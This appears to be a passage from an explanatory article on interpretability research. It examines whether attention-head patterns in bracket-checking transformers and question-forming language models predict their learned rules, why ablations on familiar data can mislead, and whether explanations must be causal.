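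A more serious limitation is that the result depends on which strings the team uses to sort the heads. When it sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening heads of either type tended to lower accuracy on withheld strings. The advance predictions in the table above rely on heads sorted this way. So the evidence that a pattern can work against the rule it predicts comes from heads that a researcher can identify only by using the withheld strings. Some of the difference between the two ways of sorting probably comes from the sign-matching heads that become violation detectors on withheld strings.

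### Why familiar strings hide the damage

On familiar strings, flattening all the attention lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average. Across networks, the effects on the two kinds of string are only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could easily conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter.

The team suggests that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. One such backup could be a head that spreads the end token's attention evenly over the string. This head computes the share of each kind of bracket, which is enough to detect every unbalanced familiar string because they all have unequal counts. Flattening the attention leaves this backup intact and may even improve it. The network needs the brackets' positions only for the withheld strings.

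The team concludes that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. That seems right if the test strings don't need the mechanism, in which case the solution is to test on strings that do.

The Harvard team looked for the same kind of reversal in a second task, using 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts with "Doesn't", while a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary starts with "Does". The training sentences fit both rules. In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers attends strongly to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences.

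Of the models with such a head, 76 percent favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85 percent of all the models that did so. Those figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head favoured the main auxiliary, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it (40 percent). The head is therefore a useful but far from decisive sign. Flattening these heads changed the models' average score by less than one percentage point, so the pattern predicted the rule without measurably helping or hindering it. The team treats the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, but does not claim that they are common.

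### Why even attention can be enough

A network can still work after its attention patterns are flattened, because those patterns are only part of what its heads do. Wen and colleagues show how in their proof that uniform attention can be enough to continue strings with several types of bracket.

Their proof concerns two-layer networks in which the first layer's output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Inserting a matched pair such as `[]` into a string must not change which closing bracket is legal next. The two partners' contributions to the second layer's weighted sum should therefore cancel. Wen and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner be the same for every closing bracket from which the layer attends. The ratio of the two weights is then constant, and the network can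 learn fixed vectors that cancel at that ratio.

Uniform attention meets the condition, because every difference is zero. For the string `([]`, the second layer then averages the vectors of the three brackets. If the vectors for `[` at depth 2 and its partner `]` are exact opposites, they cancel, leaving a third of the vector for `(`. This is enough to determine that if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be `)`. The attention map doesn't show this information, because all three weights are equal.

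When Wen and colleagues trained networks to meet the condition more closely, the networks did better on longer strings. But someone looking for a familiar structure in an attention map wouldn't see the condition.

The classification task allows a similar solution. In the hand-built checker from *The Transformer Cookbook*, the second attention layer gathers the error signals, but it does not need to attend more strongly to violations to do so. That could be why 32 percent of the Harvard networks that reject more than half of the withheld strings have no hierarchical head. So an attention map without visible structure is poor evidence that a network ignores nesting.

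### Does an explanation have to survive intervention?

The Harvard team argues from these results that predicting how a network will behave on new data is a goal in its own right, separate from identifying the parts that cause the behaviour. The same group's earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), used the bracket task to challenge the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

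The team calls its position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and needn't describe what exists. On this view, a hierarchical head is useful if it helps researchers predict what the network will do, whether or not the network uses it. The team points out that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. It also points out that interventions can mislead. Gene editing, for example, can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive an experiment may be unusual in having a defective version of it. Flattening every attention head is a similarly drastic change to a network.

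*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that saying a head "mediates" a behaviour is a causal claim. Such a claim has to specify what would happen under some intervention, which evidence of an association can't establish. In the bracket networks, the correlation suggested that sign-matching heads help the network check nesting, but ablation showed that this was wrong for the heads sorted on withheld strings.

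There is also evidence that features which help cause a model's behaviour are better at predicting it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar examples. Across tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions, the most robust predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. This counts against treating causal role as irrelevant to prediction. It doesn't contradict the bracket results, because the Harvard team predicted which of two rules each network had learned, not whether its answers would be correct.

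Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. The Harvard team claims only that networks with sign-matching heads usually reject the withheld strings. This describes a population of networks, so no ablation can refute it. The further claim that such a head causes a particular network to reject those strings has to be tested by intervening on that network.

There is still dispute over how far a correlation can be trusted in a new situation. The heads' success rate at predicting the rule falls from 85 to 73 percent when the depth and weight decay are new, and it could fall further with different training data. If the heads predict the rule because both depend on an earlier computation of elevation, the correlation should hold wherever that dependence holds. Testing this explanation would require intervening on the earlier layer, so a causal account would be useful even to someone who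 cares only about prediction.

The question matters in practice because *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability, if people could trust it, could evaluate models more richly than benchmark scores do. The correlation in the Harvard study came from a population of similar models with known behaviour, but an evaluator usually has one model to judge and may have no such population.

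### Is head 2.1 a violation detector?

Head 2.1 of Redwood's network looks like a violation-detecting head, because it attends mostly to positions that fail the horizon test and what it copies from them pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". This classification is an inference, since nobody seems to have applied the Harvard team's definition to that network.

The definition would need some changes first. Head 2.1 sends its information to the start token, and the network measures shares from the right-hand end. In a string with equal counts, a position fails the horizon test when the elevation just before it is negative, so each failure is one place to the right of a violation. In `())()(`, the violations are at positions 3 and 5, and the horizon failures are at positions 4 and 6. Under the Harvard definition, a head that picked out the failures perfectly would appear to favour two positions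 that are not violations.

Even with the positions shifted, head 2.1 might not meet the strict standard. The Redwood team's formula for head 0.0 covers only opening brackets, so failures at closing brackets may produce a weaker signal and get less attention. For instance, positions 2 and 3 in `)))(((` fail the horizon test but hold closing brackets.

The training data may explain why Redwood's network has something like a violation detector while most hierarchical heads in the Harvard networks are sign-matching. Redwood's data included unbalanced strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A head that attended away from the failures in these strings would have made them harder to reject, so training would have tended to correct it. The Harvard training data had no such strings, so nothing in it discouraged sign-matching.

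The causal evidence for head 2.1 concerns its output more than its attention pattern. In causal scrubbing, the network still did fairly well when researchers replaced the head's output with its output on another string that had the same horizon result. That doesn't show whether the head has to concentrate its attention on the failures, because attention spread evenly would also pick up some of their signal.

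The Harvard ablation can't settle this if it flattens every head. Redwood's network uses two-way attention, so equal weights in head 0.0 would average over the whole string from every position. Every position would then receive the same share, p_1, leaving the later layers no separate shares to test. Flattening only head 2.1 avoids this problem, and it would dilute a single failure much more than many failures. If the concentrated pattern matters, the network should start accepting equal-count strings with a single failure while still rejecting most of those with many.
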